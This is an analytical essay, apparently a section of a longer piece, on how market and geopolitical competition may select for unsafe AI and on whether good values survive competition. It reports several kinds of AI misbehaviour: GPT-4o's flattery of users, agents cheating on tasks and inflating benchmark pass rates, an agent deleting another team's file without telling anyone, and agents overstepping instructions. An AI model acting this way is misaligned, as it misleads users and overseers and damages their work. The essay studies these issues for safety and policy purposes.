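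The behavioral selection model contains no measured quantities, so it helps in listing possibilities but not in estimating how likely they are. In a later post, *Clarifying the role of the behavioral selection model*, Mallen regrets not stressing that the model leaves out how an AI's own reflection might change its motivations. One reader of *The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations* asked what happens if AIs keep learning after release. Customers would then continue the selection, and their approval may be a worse guide than a developer's tests.

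### GPT-4o and its admirers

An update to GPT-4o, then the standard model in OpenAI's chatbot ChatGPT, demonstrated this in April 2025. OpenAI finished releasing the update on 25 April, and the new version flattered people excessively. Users posted examples in which it praised hopeless business ideas and congratulated someone for giving up their medication. OpenAI began withdrawing the update on 28 April.

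According to OpenAI, the update had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which weakened the main reward signal that had kept flattery in check. People tend to give a thumbs-up to answers that agree with them, so training made the model more agreeable. Trials with a small number of users had gone well. Some expert testers had said that the model felt slightly off, but OpenAI had no specific test for flattery and relied on the quantitative results.

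This is the process that El and Zou simulated, at the scale of a real product. The company trained on a proxy and so, like a breeder, selected for the wrong trait. It wasn't runaway evolution, since the company that made the change also reversed it within days, after public ridicule. Milder flattery would have attracted less ridicule and might have lasted much longer.

In August 2025 OpenAI launched GPT-5 and removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT. Thousands of users protested, many under the slogan "keep4o", and some said they had lost a friend. Within about a day OpenAI promised to bring the model back for paying customers. GPT-4o avoided retirement because people were attached to it, which required no plan or wish on the model's part. This is close to what Hendrycks meant when he listed being hard to remove among the traits that might spread.

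When users campaigned for GPT-4o, many said they missed its warmth or its style in creative writing. The most flattering version had been gone for months, so flattery alone doesn't explain the campaign. But a company that sees customers pay to keep a warm model has a reason to make the next one warm too, and warmth and flattery may well be correlated.

The reprieve ended in February 2026, when OpenAI removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT despite more protests. OpenAI said that only 0.1% of users were still choosing it each day. That figure is a poor measure of the model's appeal, because free users couldn't choose it and paying users had to select it by hand. OpenAI's choice of default influenced which model people used much more than their attachment to GPT-4o did.

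### Does the market reward cheating?

If customers can't tell cheating from good work, models that cheat should do well. In December 2026, the security company Gray Swan launched its *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which includes a test of how often AI agents cheat on ordinary tasks. The test covers 20 models and 25 scenarios. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) describes an agent that had to free up space in a shared file store. It deleted a large file that another team was still using, then finished without telling anyone.

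OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8% of runs and its GPT-6.2 Sol in 1.1%. Google's Gemini 4 Neon cheated in 8.0%, Gemini 4 Hydrogen in 18.6% and Gemini 3.8 Flash in 62.8%. InternetUA's *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026), a Ukrainian news report, adds 4.1% for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 and 50.9% for Grok 4.7. OpenAI and Anthropic made the seven models that cheated least.

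This seems at first to be evidence against the theory that competition produces AI agents that cheat. Two of the most successful companies in a fiercely competitive market sell the most honest agents, and some of the most capable models cheat least. Competition has at least not forced every developer to sell a model that cheats a lot.

But one set of scores from one moment can't show what the market rewards. To tell whether selection favours cheating, we also need to know how fast the use of each model grows, which the tracker doesn't measure. OpenAI and Anthropic may be popular for other reasons, such as their models' ability, and may have used the revenue to pay for better training against cheating. In that case, their success would have made their models more honest. The large differences between Google's own models also make it doubtful that a company's market position explains much.

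A fall in average cheating over time doesn't show that the market selects against cheating, because retraining can lower the average even while customers move to the model that cheats more. Suppose two models each have half the market, and one cheats in 1% of runs and the other in 50%, for an average of 25.5%. A year later, the model that cheats more has 60% of the market, but its developer has retrained it and it now cheats in 20% of runs. The average has fallen to 12.4%. The shift in market share alone would have raised it by 4.9 percentage points, but retraining lowered it by 18.

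Some evidence suggests that retraining matters a lot. *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations*, from the UK's AI Security Institute, reports cheating in all of the institute's capability tests. According to CyberScoop, the institute found that more capable models were no more likely to cheat, and its researchers blame training methods. If they are right, developers can reduce cheating without giving up ability, and the differences in Gray Swan's figures reflect how hard each developer has tried.

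Cheating rates also depend on the instructions. Kouremetis (2026), in *Every Model Cheats*, gave 22 models 23 cybersecurity tasks. Strict warnings reduced cheating from 33.0% to 8.5%, although four models cheated more when warned. So a ranking based on one set of prompts may not hold when customers use different ones.

In the same study, models given no warnings passed 41.5% of tasks on average but solved only 26.1% without cheating. Some models' scores were up to five times too high. A customer who compared published pass rates would unintentionally favour the models that cheated most successfully. Those models would lose this advantage if the benchmark's owners audited each pass, as Kouremetis did.

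Customers notice some misbehaviour on their own. *Your AIs don't do what you want. This is really bad*, from the website Reward Hacking in the Wild, has collected 3,607 public complaints about AI agents. An AI classifier sorted them, and nobody has verified the incidents. About 43% concern agents that did more than the user asked, 17% concern destructive actions such as deleting files, and only 6% concern reward hacking. Reward hacking may be rarer, or users may report it less because they notice missing files at once but may never find out that an agent rigged a test. Separating these explanations would require auditing a random sample of real jobs, including ones that customers were happy with.

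## How strongly competition shapes firms and states

Customers decide which AI companies grow, even when they can't tell a rigged test from honest work. Many selection arguments assume that this pressure overrides whatever a company's managers want, so that a developer that spends money on safety must eventually stop or go out of business. Economists have argued since 1950 about a similar claim, that competition forces firms to maximise profit.

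### Do markets weed out firms that don't maximise profit?

Textbook economics assumes that a firm chooses whatever earns the most profit. In *Uncertainty, Evolution, and Economic Theory* (1950), the economist Armen Alchian objected that nobody can do this when the future is uncertain, because every plan has a range of possible results. If one plan has a higher average profit than another but also a wider spread of gains and losses, there is no fact about which plan "maximises profit".

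Alchian proposed looking at firms' results instead of their managers' motives. Firms survive if they make a profit and disappear if they make losses, whatever their managers were thinking. If thousands of travellers leave Chicago on roads they pick at random, and only one road has petrol stations, an economist who knows where the stations are can predict where the traffic will be without knowing anything about the travellers. Likewise, if wages rise, firms that happen to use less labour have lower costs and a better chance of surviving, so the average firm will use less labour even if no manager reacts to the change.

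Real managers do react, often by copying whatever successful firms seem to have in common. Some copy badly and find something better by accident. In Alchian's scheme, imitation corresponds to heredity, innovation to mutation, and profit to natural selection.

This is a modest theory, in which a firm needs only to make some profit to survive. That means being better than its actual competitors, which is possible even if every firm in the market is badly run. Luck matters too, so lasting a hundred years doesn't prove that a company is well run. Alchian borrowed an example from the mathematician Émile Borel, in which a million pairs of Parisians toss coins once a second for eight hours a day, and each pair stops when its two players are level again. After ten years, about a hundred pairs would still be playing.

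Milton Friedman made a much stronger claim in 1953, in a passage quoted in the review *Evolutionary Logics of Strategy and Organization*. He allowed that a firm's behaviour might come from habit or pure chance, but he argued that firms whose behaviour happened to match well-informed profit maximisation would prosper and expand, while the rest would lose resources. He concluded that economists could treat firms as if they maximised profit. Pessimists about AI need something close to Friedman's version, because under Alchian's a developer that spends more on safety than it has to can survive as long as it stays in profit.

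### Winter's objections

Sidney Winter tested Friedman's claim in his doctoral dissertation at Yale by building simple models of an industry. Winter (2016), in *Pursuing the Evolutionary Agenda in Economics and Management Research*, recalls that the conclusion depended on several assumptions Friedman hadn't mentioned.

Tokumaru, in *Innovation and Organization*, explains the main limits on how strongly competition shapes firms. Selection needs continuity, because a firm that acts at random can't carry this year's good decision into next year. Winter therefore distinguished a firm's actions, which markets reward, from the rule behind them, which is the only part that persists. Two firms with different rules may act identically under present conditions, and competition then can't separate them. For example, one AI developer may test each model for a month out of conviction while another does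 it because an insurer insists, and the two will look the same until the insurer drops the requirement.

When profitable firms expand, they also push up the price of what they buy, and their way of working may then no longer be the most profitable. A steady supply of badly run new firms can keep bad management common, no matter how quickly the market removes them. In a simulation by the economist Ulrich Witt, profit-maximising firms earned the most but survived less well than firms that followed simpler rules, because they kept too little slack to cope with unexpected changes in demand.

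Edith Penrose had already made a different objection in 1952. She argued that uncertainty pushes firms to change their environment rather than just wait to see whether they survive in it. An economist who wants to predict which firms will survive would have to foresee all of these efforts and the reactions to them. Her argument applies well to AI companies, which lobby governments, sign exclusive deals for chips and try to shape what customers expect.

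In their 1982 book *An Evolutionary Theory of Economic Change*, Winter and Richard Nelson built an alternative theory around routines, the procedures and rules of thumb by which organisations get most things done. They argued that even big decisions about investment and research largely follow such rules. Winter adds that the profit motive is usually strongest at the top of a company, far from most operating decisions. So a safety review may stay in place for years because nobody has thought about it, or disappear in a reorganisation unrelated to its cost.

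Competition may still be strong. Winter objects that a good theory should explain when profit maximisation is a reasonable assumption and when it isn't. Forecasts about AI have the same gap, since they rarely specify how much more a developer could spend on safety before competition forced it to stop.

### What markets reward

Market selection happens, but economists took some time to measure what it acts on. Suppose one factory makes 100 boxes per worker per day and sells them for $1 each, while another makes 80 and sells them for $1.50 because customers prefer its service. The first factory is more efficient, but the second earns more per worker, $120 a day against $100. Economists who record only revenue will rate the second as more productive.

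In their 2008 article *Reallocation, Firm Turnover and Efficiency*, Foster, Haltiwanger and Syverson studied industries where they could see each producer's prices and quantities separately. More efficient producers tended to charge less. Efficiency and demand both affected which producers survived, and earlier studies had understated both effects by mixing them together. Selection was therefore stronger than economists had thought, but it acted on profitability, which depends on customers' tastes as well as costs.

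A slow safety check raises an AI developer's costs, just as extra labour raises a factory's, and if nothing else changes, it makes the developer less likely to survive. But if customers will pay more for a model that doesn't delete their files, the check also raises demand. The outcome depends on which effect is larger, and no general theory of competition can settle that.

Selection among firms can also be slow and erratic. *Evolutionary Logics of Strategy and Organization* describes models in which an industry takes a very long time to stabilise, and in which weak strategies can survive against stronger ones if they become established early. In work by Denrell, Liu and Le Mens, performance depends on skill and luck. If luck tends to last and is occasionally enormous, the top performers are eventually mostly lucky ones, and selection can even work against the most skilled firms. Large organisations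 may also survive because their size protects them rather than because they compete well. For example, a large technology company with a profitable advertising business can fund a mediocre AI model for a long time.

Bad traits can also "hitchhike" on good ones. Suppose the most successful AI company has brilliant engineers and a tiny safety team. The company succeeds because of its engineers, but rivals can't easily tell, and some may cut their own safety teams hoping to catch up. Carelessness would then spread by imitation even though it had never helped any company compete. Caution could spread the same way if the market leader happened to be careful.

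Market selection handles rare disasters worse than its defenders suggest, though, because investors can learn very little about them from profits. Suppose careless developers grow 5% a year faster than careful ones but run a 1% yearly risk of an accident that destroys the company. After ten years, about 90% of the careless developers are still in business. If the two groups started with equal shares of the market, the careless group is 1.47 times as large as the careful one. The result would be the same if each accident also killed thousands of strangers, because a company can't lose more than everything it has.

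Friedman noted, as an exception to his rule, that a firm that loses money can survive if outsiders keep funding it. OpenAI depended on investors for years while it spent more than it earned, so during that time the selection was mostly done by investors betting on future profits. Investors can be more patient than customers, but also more impressed by speed.

### A race to build the first AI

If leaders expect caution to put them at a competitive disadvantage, they may abandon caution in advance, so a firm can become careless even if no careful firm has failed. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models this situation for a race to build the first very powerful AI.

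In the model, n teams compete. Each has an ability c, drawn at random between 0 and μ, and chooses a level of safety s between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). The team with the highest c − s finishes first. Its AI works safely with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster. A larger μ means ability matters more compared with risk-taking. If μ is 1, dropping every precaution exactly makes up for the largest possible gap in ability.

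A team values its own success at 1 and a disaster at 0. If another team succeeds, the first team gets 1 − e, where e stands for enmity. At e = 0 the team doesn't mind who wins, and at e = 1 a rival's success is as bad as a disaster. The model's solution is a Nash equilibrium, a set of choices in which no team can gain by changing only its own choice.

Suppose two teams have μ = 1 and e = 1, and neither knows its own ability or the other's. If both choose complete safety, each wins half the time, for an expected value of 0.5. If one team lowers its safety to 0.9, its chance of winning rises to 59.5%, and its expected value rises to 0.595 × 0.9, or about 0.54. The other team has the same reason to cut safety, and both keep cutting until they reach s = 0.5. A team that then cut further, to 0.4, would lower its expected value from 0.25 to 0.595 × 0.4 = 0.238. Each team ends up with half the expected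 value it would have had if both had stayed completely safe, and the chance of disaster is 50%.

In general, when the teams know nothing about ability, the equilibrium is

s = μ/(en)

or complete safety if this comes to more than 1. A small cut in safety of size ε raises a team's chance of winning by ε/μ, and winning in place of a rival is worth se. The cut also makes the AI more dangerous in the 1/n of cases where the team would have won anyway. The formula is the point at which this gain and loss are equal.

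If the enmity is halved to e = 0.5, two teams that both choose complete safety get 0.75 each, and a team that cuts its safety to 0.9 gets only about 0.74, so neither has a reason to cut safety. In this model, then, two competitors can race for an enormous prize without taking any risks, provided that each would be moderately content to see the other succeed.

The table gives the chance of disaster for μ = 1.

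| Teams and enmity | Nobody knows any team's ability | Each team knows only its own | Everyone knows everyone's |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two teams, e = 0.5 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| Two teams, e = 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| Five teams, e = 0.5 | 60% | 72% | 67% |
| Five teams, e = 1 | 80% | 83% | 83% |

In this model, more teams and more enmity raise the risk, and so, more surprisingly, does knowledge of the teams' abilities. A team that learns it is weak compensates by taking more risks. If everyone's ability is public, the leader takes only as much care as its lead allows, because any more would tempt the runner-up to overtake by being reckless. The leader's safety level is then its lead divided by e, the level of enmity. With e = 1 and a lead of 0.1, it takes 10% of full precautions.

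Extra teams can occasionally reduce the risk. When ability matters much more than risk-taking and each team knows only its own ability, only weak teams take risks, and a larger group is unlikely to contain only weak teams. With μ = 5 and e = 0.5, the risk is 3% with two teams and 1.3% with five.

Current AI development looks more like the right-hand column of the table than the left, since companies publish benchmark scores and anyone can try a rival's model on the day it is released. Armstrong and colleagues suggest that secrecy might sometimes reduce the danger, but note that it can also make trust harder to build. They put more hope in merging teams, building trust and favouring kinds of research in which being careless gives a team little advantage.

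The percentages aren't forecasts. The model has a single winner, and only the winner's precautions matter. It has no customers, courts or regulators, and precautions never make the product better. These assumptions exaggerate the pressure on a company that sells thousands of small improvements to repeat customers. But the model also makes optimistic assumptions. Its teams know exactly how dangerous their choices are and count a disaster as a total loss, whereas real executives may underestimate the danger, and most of the harm might fall on other people.

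### Competition between states

Some forecasters expect rivalry between governments to drive AI development even if companies slow down. The political scientist Allan Dafoe gave a general account of this pressure in *On Technological Determinism* (2015). He argued that something like technological determinism can be true, although scholars mostly use the term as an insult for the belief that technology follows its own path and forces society to follow. He called his proposed mechanism military–economic adaptationism. Societies that adopt technologies and institutions that make them richer or stronger tend to survive, spread and attract imitators, while others fall behind or come under their control. In the long run, competition therefore limits which kinds of society can last.

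Dafoe attached conditions to this. The most important is the scale of analysis. A historian studying one laboratory over five years will see people making choices that could easily have gone differently, while the same events can look forced when whole societies are compared over centuries. The strength of the constraint also depends on how intense the competition is and how much advantage a technology actually gives.

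Competition constrained Japan much more after 1853 than before. Its rulers had restricted contact with the West for more than two centuries, which they could do while no stronger power was pressing them. American warships arrived in 1853, and after 1868 a new government built railways, modern industry and a conscript army within a few decades. It had real choices about how to modernise, but it probably had to modernise if Japan was to remain independent.

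The mechanism gives good reason to expect governments to want powerful AI, but much less reason to expect them to want unsafe AI, since a weapon that disobeys orders is no use to an army. The danger arises when keeping control takes time, for instance when waiting for a human to approve each decision would let an enemy strike first. States that fall behind are also less likely to disappear than they used to be, as conquest has eliminated very few countries since 1945. Most of the pressure today comes from leaders' fear of what a rival might do. This kind of pressure is closer to the race model than to natural selection, and enmity between great powers may well be high. Armstrong and colleagues left out the worst case, in which a team would prefer a disaster to its rival's victory.

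### Safety promises that depend on rivals

Some AI companies have written the behaviour of their competitors into their own safety rules. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, revised in April 2025, sets out which dangerous abilities the company tests for and what safeguards it requires. If another developer releases a system with such abilities but without comparable safeguards, OpenAI may lower its own requirements. It must first confirm that this has happened, judge that the change won't meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, and announce the change publicly. It must also keep its safeguards more protective than the other developer's.

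OpenAI argues in its defence that a rival's release would already have raised the risk, so OpenAI's own safeguards could do less to reduce it. This makes sense in some cases. For example, if anyone can download a model that explains how to make a certain poison, another company's refusal to explain it protects fewer people.

The requirement to stay above the rival keeps companies from lowering their safeguards indefinitely, because a company that follows it can never undercut the least careful developer. But it lets that developer set the minimum for everyone else. Suppose three companies' safeguards would stop 90%, 80% and 30% of attempts at misuse. Under such a clause, the two careful companies could both drop to just above 30% if each honestly judged that its own change added little to the overall risk, even though together they would remove most of the protection.

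Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy began in 2023 with a promise to pause training if the company's safeguards fell behind its models' abilities. Later versions allowed Anthropic to lower its safeguards if another developer passed a danger threshold without equivalent protection, though it would have to acknowledge the risk and press the US government to act. The third version, released in February 2026, separated what Anthropic would do alone from what it thought the whole industry should do, and dropped the general promise to pause alone. The company argued that if careful developers stopped while others continued, the least careful would set the pace, and careful ones would lose the ability to do useful safety research. It would still consider a delay if it were leading the race and thought the risk of catastrophe was significant.

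This is close to the equilibrium of the race model with public information, in which the leader can take as many safety precautions as its lead allows. Anthropic's defence is also a version of "if we do not, someone else will", which can be true of each company separately but false of all of them together.

### Selection, fear or excuse?

When a company relaxes its safeguards and mentions competitors, there are at least three possible explanations, and they call for different evidence.

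The company may be right that careless firms win, but if so, careful developers should be losing customers, staff or funding because of their caution. Anthropic's change in 2026 is poor evidence of this, because the company had just raised $30 billion and its revenue was growing very quickly. Caution may have slowed the company, but it had not driven it out of the market.

Or the leaders may believe that careless firms win, whether or not it's true. The race model depends entirely on such expectations, and no team in it goes bankrupt. If every leader is convinced that the others will cut corners, they may all do so in a market where careful firms would have done well. Better information about what customers want and what rivals are doing could then help, though it wouldn't if careless firms really did win.

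Or the leaders may want to move fast anyway, for money, fame or scientific curiosity, and find rivalry a respectable reason to give.

Winter's distinction between actions and rules explains why outsiders struggle to tell whether a company sincerely fears its rivals or is using them as an excuse to hurry. Both kinds of company act the same way until conditions change. A company with sincere fears should become more careful when it gains a long lead or when its rivals accept verifiable limits, while one making excuses will find another reason to hurry. Supporting strict rules that bind everyone is some evidence of sincerity, but a market leader may also support such rules because smaller competitors can't afford to follow them.

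Most companies probably act from a mixture of motives, and individual executives may not know how much each one matters. The available evidence that fear and ambition drive AI companies is stronger than the evidence that competition has actually selected against careful ones. There are only a handful of leading developers, and they have competed for only a few years, so selection has had little time to have much effect.

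### Why flying became safer

Boudry and Friederich explain why competition didn't erode safety in aviation. Better physics and engineering made flying safer, as did national and international regulation. Passengers also cared a great deal about safety, so an airline with a bad record could lose business. After the 1988 bombing of a Pan Am flight over Lockerbie, investigators found serious failures in the airline's security, and the legal settlements that followed contributed to its bankruptcy.

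Buyers and courts made carelessness expensive, so the market selected against it. This protection is incomplete even in aviation. Boeing's 737 MAX crashed twice, in 2018 and 2019, killing 346 people. A committee of the US House of Representatives concluded that pressure to compete with a new Airbus model had pushed Boeing to cut costs and protect its schedule. After the second crash, regulators grounded the aircraft for well over a year, which cost the company far more than it had saved.

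Boudry and Friederich's other example is nuclear power. Its safety standards rose, although early critics had predicted that competition to build cheap reactors quickly would weaken them. Nuclear power now causes very few deaths per unit of energy, even counting accidents. Some analysts complain that the rules are now so strict that they hold back a clean source of energy.

Nuclear power is a weaker example of safe competition than aviation, though. Many reactors belong to state companies or to utilities whose prices the government sets, and households can't usually refuse electricity from a reactor they distrust. Regulators did much to make reactors safe. Operators also had a strong reason to watch each other, since an accident at one plant could turn the public against all of them. After the Three Mile Island accident in 1979, American operators founded an institute to inspect one another's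 plants.

Customers put some pressure on AI companies to make safe products, as passengers do on airlines. A business that loses its files to a careless agent can switch to another supplier. But customers protect people less in AI than in aviation, because many victims of unsafe AI would not be the ones who bought it. A hacker, for example, would be satisfied with an agent that obeys him when he uses it to harm others. Buyers also can't reward honesty they have no way of checking.

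Liability could fill some of this gap by making developers pay for harm to strangers. It works best when investigators can trace the damage to a particular product, as they usually can after a plane crash. It's much harder to show which model helped write a malicious program, or whether the attackers would have managed without it. Liability also has little effect on disasters that would cost more than the company is worth. The nuclear industry has this problem too, and since 1957 US law has capped what operators owe after an accident while requiring them to carry insurance.

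Regulators have the hardest job. Boudry and Friederich point out that nuclear engineers can list specific ways for a reactor to fail, such as a loss of coolant, and design tests for each. AI, by contrast, might cause harm through biological weapons, concentrated political power, systems that seize resources, or something nobody has thought of. Aviation authorities approve each type of aircraft before it carries passengers, but American AI developers can release a model without a comparable licence.

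Boudry and Friederich answer that a wide range of uses also means a wide range of tests and rules, all chosen by people, so it gives no reason to expect selfish AI. That is a fair reply about selfishness, but it addresses careless companies less well, because a developer can pass every existing test and still skip the expensive work of looking for dangers that nobody has a test for.

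## Whether good values can survive long-run competition

Even if engineers learned to make every AI do exactly what its owner wants, and regulators stopped the careless developers, owners would still compete with each other. An owner who spends a tenth of her income on music has less to invest than a rival who spends nothing on it. According to the broadest version of the selection argument, the wealth of owners who spend on leisure, art or kindness grows a little more slowly, so their share of the world's resources shrinks until nearly everything belongs to those who care only about growth.

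### Minds that drop whatever costs too much

Bostrom's 2004 essay *The Future of Human Evolution* describes two ways good values could lose out in long-run competition. Both start with uploads, which are human minds running as software. An upload could copy itself in minutes, so selection could work far faster among uploads than among people.

In his first story, uploads outsource their thinking. An upload that is slow at arithmetic or negotiation buys a standard module that does the job better, and uploads that outsource more outcompete those that outsource less. Eventually only modules remain, trading with each other. If consciousness depended on how a human mind integrates its functions, this society would be rich and clever but have no conscious members, much like the planet George Eliot imagined in 1879.

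In the second story, the uploads stay conscious but stop having fun. People enjoy jokes, dancing and friendship for their own sake, perhaps because such things once helped their ancestors find mates and allies. In a different environment, selection might favour endless dull work. Art and play could still survive as signals of quality, like the peacock's tail, since only a healthy peacock can grow a large one. Bostrom replies that advanced minds may have more efficient ways to prove their quality, such as letting a trusted auditor inspect them.

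The second story is stronger. Nobody knows whether consciousness makes a system less competitive. Evolution produced conscious animals under fierce competition, so consciousness was either useful or a harmless by-product of something useful, but engineers can choose designs that no animal could have evolved. Leisure is more obviously a disadvantage because it takes time. Some leisure makes up for the time it takes, because exhausted people work badly, but software may not get tired.

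### The fastest settlers

The economist Robin Hanson had already put the argument in mathematical form in *Burning the Cosmic Commons* (1998), which models the settlement of space. Ships, which he calls seeds, found colonies at "oases" such as stars, and the colonies launch more seeds. If a colony launches N seeds and one in A survives the journey, the colony leaves G = N/A successors. Its descendants spread at a speed of x/T, where x is the distance between successive colonies and T is the time between their foundings, including the years spent at the oasis.

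At the edge of settlement, selection favours the largest x/T that keeps G at 1 or more. If the leading settlers produced more than one successor each, some of their descendants could leave earlier and pull ahead without dying out. So the settlers who stay in front are those who build just enough seeds to replace themselves and then leave.

Suppose a seed takes 100 years to cross 50 light-years, and one seed in about 1,000 survives. A new colony can launch one seed immediately, and the number it can launch doubles every five years. After 50 years it can launch 1,024 seeds, enough for about one to survive, so its line advances 50 light-years every 150 years. If settlers stay another century to build concert halls, their line advances 50 light-years every 250 years. After 3,000 years, the faster line is 1,000 light-years out and the slower one 600. The slower settlers can launch about a billion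 seeds from each colony, but most of those seeds will reach places that others have already settled.

Selection also strongly favours tough ships. In Hanson's model, a trillion ordinary seeds at the leading edge are worth as much as a million that penetrate twice as far. Behind the edge, the model predicts large quiet regions with vast unused resources, rather than a galaxy packed with ruthless settlers. Few colonists stay far behind, and those who do are in a hurry to catch up. Hanson suggests this may explain why Earth's neighbourhood looks empty.

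Hanson's result depends on explicit assumptions. Settlers' values must vary or mutate, colonies must be free to act on them, and the process must last long enough for selection to sort them. He also assumes that nobody enforces property rights in unclaimed oases, and thinks enforcement would be hard when the seeds travel at a large fraction of the speed of light. *Space races*, a paper from Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, contrasts his short hops with a model in which settlers travel very long distances in one jump. That takes few generations, so selection has much less opportunity to act. In a later essay, *Rapacious Hardscrapple Frontier* (2008), Hanson makes the outcome depend on how strongly our descendants coordinate during a crucial era.

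### Why the present looks so gentle

Rich people today have few children, spend years studying poetry and send money to strangers. If competition eliminates such habits, it seems to do so slowly. In his 2009 essay *This Is the Dream Time*, Hanson explains this by arguing that we live in an exceptional period. Most people in history lived near subsistence, where a serious mistake could kill them. Then income started to grow faster than population, and people became rich enough to act on false beliefs and unadaptive values for a whole lifetime without much harm. He expects our distant descendants to live near subsistence again, because populations can eventually grow faster than wealth.

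Human populations grow slowly, but a population of AI workers could grow much faster. If anyone can copy a digital worker in minutes, owners will keep adding copies until the last one earns barely enough to pay for its hardware and electricity. A copy that spends a tenth of its time on poetry may then earn too little to cover those costs.

Hanson's evidence from people is weaker. He points to groups such as the Hutterites, a Christian community that grows much faster than the population around it. This growth depends on the children staying. A group with six surviving children per couple triples every generation if they all stay. If two in three leave, it doesn't grow, because the transmission term of the Price equation cancels the selection term. Hutterite families are also much smaller than they were in 1950.

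In *Dreamtime Drift*, written fifteen years after the essay, Hanson says he had noticed that selection pressure had fallen but missed that culture was now changing faster from within. He also hadn't thought much about how painful a return to stronger selection might be. The original essay did leave room for choice. In its closing passage, quoted in First Things' *The Delusional Future of Free Association*, Hanson suggests that a few coordination choices made in our time could permanently change the options open to our descendants.

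### Traps that nobody wants

*Meditations on Moloch* (2014), by the psychiatrist and blogger Scott Alexander, brought this argument to a much wider audience. Alexander uses Moloch, the devouring god in a poem by Allen Ginsberg, as a name for systems that nobody can stop even though everyone inside them hates them.

In one of his examples, a thousand fish farms share a lake, and each earns $1,000 a month. Each farm's waste lowers every farm's earnings by $1, so none of them earns anything. A filter for a farm's waste costs $300 a month, and when every farm has one, each earns $700. Then a farmer called Steve switches his off. He earns $999 while everyone else earns $699, so others copy him. After 400 farmers have done so, Steve earns $600, less than when everybody filtered, but switching his filter back on would cost him another $299. The farmers sign a pact, but one of them ignores it and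 others start switching off their filters again.

Alexander sees the same pattern wherever people compete for one thing and can get more of it by sacrificing something else. Those who make the sacrifice do better, and the rest follow or drop out. He thinks spare resources, physical limits, the need to please customers and voters, and coordination have so far prevented the worst outcomes. But technology can remove some of these protections. For example, an employer can't make people work without sleep, but could run software all night.

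*Slaying Alexander's Moloch* replies that Alexander seems to assume people are entirely selfish, and that making them 95% selfish would change a lot. In the lake example, that wouldn't be enough to make a farmer pay for a $300 filter. His filter saves him $1 and his neighbours $999. If he values each dollar they save at five cents, the filter is worth only about $51 to him. He would have to value each of their dollars at about 30 cents to justify buying it. If the filter cost $50, however, five cents would be enough.

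The bigger gap in Alexander's example is that the lake has no government. Every farmer would vote for a law with inspections and a $500 fine, because they would all earn $700 instead of nothing. The farmers all want the same thing, so their conflict is with one another rather than between values and competition. The example therefore gives little evidence about what happens when some competitors want the lake dirty.

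### Stealing the winner's strategy

In *The strategy-stealing assumption* (2019), the AI alignment researcher Paul Christiano gave the most useful reason to think that good values can survive competition. The name comes from game theory. In games such as Hex, where an extra move never hurts, the second player can't have a winning strategy, because the first player could make any opening move and then steal it.

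His own argument is about shares of influence. Suppose people control 99% of the world's resources and an AI with alien goals controls 1%. The human resources can be divided into 99 parts, each as large as the AI's. Whatever the AI does to gain influence, whether it invests, builds factories or makes alliances, people can do the same with each of their 99 parts. By symmetry, each part should yield as much influence on average as the AI gets, so people should keep about 99%. They can decide later what to use it for. An AI that wants paperclips and a person who wants concert halls both need money and energy first, so they should behave alike until it's time to build.

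This is a surprisingly good answer to Bostrom's second story. Agents who love art can put it off until the competition is over and, until then, work as single-mindedly as their rivals.

Christiano was both defending the assumption and looking for exceptions to it. The most obvious exception is that people may not know how to make AI pursue their goals, in which case they can't copy the strategies an AI uses to pursue its own. People also need air and food, so they are easier to kill than machines, and rivals may be able to talk them out of their values. Some people also don't care about the distant future. If they spend their wealth now, or hand it to an AI with goals nobody has examined, the share of wealth that serves human values falls even though nobody has outcompeted them.

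A less obvious exception arises when the competitors can destroy what they are fighting over. Suppose two equally strong powers, the Gardeners and the Miners, each want to run the world. The Gardeners value their own victory at 10 and a Miner victory at 8, because life under the Miners would be tolerable. The Miners value their own victory at 10 and a Gardener victory at 0. Both value destruction at 0. Whoever attacks first has a 70% chance of winning and a 30% chance of destroying everything. If nobody attacks, each side has an even chance of winning.

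The Gardeners choose first. If they wait, the Miners will attack, since 7 is better than 5, and the Gardeners can expect 0.7 × 8 = 5.6. If they attack, they can expect 7. If they surrender, they get 8. So they surrender, although they are just as strong as the Miners and could have copied their strategy exactly. The symmetry argument works only if one side's gain is always the other side's loss, and here both can lose together.

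### Locusts and other rivals

The philosopher Joe Carlsmith asked in a 2025 talk whether goodness can compete, and his main contribution was to separate worries that people tend to confuse. One is that human workers won't be able to compete with advanced AI. He thinks they eventually won't in almost any job, but that this needn't matter for human values. When parents hire a guard for their children, the guard's labour serves the parents' values, and AI's labour could serve everyone's values in the same way.

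Another worry is that it may be harder to make an AI pursue what is good than something easy to measure, such as clicks. Carlsmith sets this alignment problem aside and asks what would remain if engineers had solved it. He distinguishes traps like the polluted lake, which every participant would want to escape, from cases in which good values are at a disadvantage even when everyone coordinates well. Alexander's essay mixes the two. Carlsmith is fairly optimistic about the traps, because better technology should make promises easier to verify.

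His example of the harder case is a "locust", an agent that wants to expand and consume as fast as possible and has no further use for what it gets. Suppose burning a whole galaxy lets a civilisation reach the next one 1% faster. An agent that wants paperclips wouldn't do it, because that would leave no galaxy to turn into paperclips. It could also agree with other paperclip-makers, or with lovers of music, to travel more slowly. A locust would refuse that deal because it likes burning the galaxy.

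Carlsmith lists several other possible handicaps:

- Good agents may refuse to lie, steal or break promises.
- The most competitive way to organise work may involve suffering or tyranny, which good agents count as a cost and their rivals don't.
- They may have fragile humans to protect.
- They may spend resources on making sure that their successors share their values.
- They may stop to think about whether they are making a mistake.

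Some good values put an agent at a more unavoidable disadvantage than others. Refusing to lie can be an advantage in any world where others can check one's record, since people offer less in return for promises they can't trust. A taste for reflection is only a small disadvantage if the reflection can wait. Protecting human bodies takes a fixed amount of resources, which would be a tiny part of what a civilisation that owned a thousand stars would have, even with a few billion people to guard. The disadvantage of an aversion to suffering is harder to dismiss, because if cruelty really were more productive, good agents could match their rivals only by being cruel.

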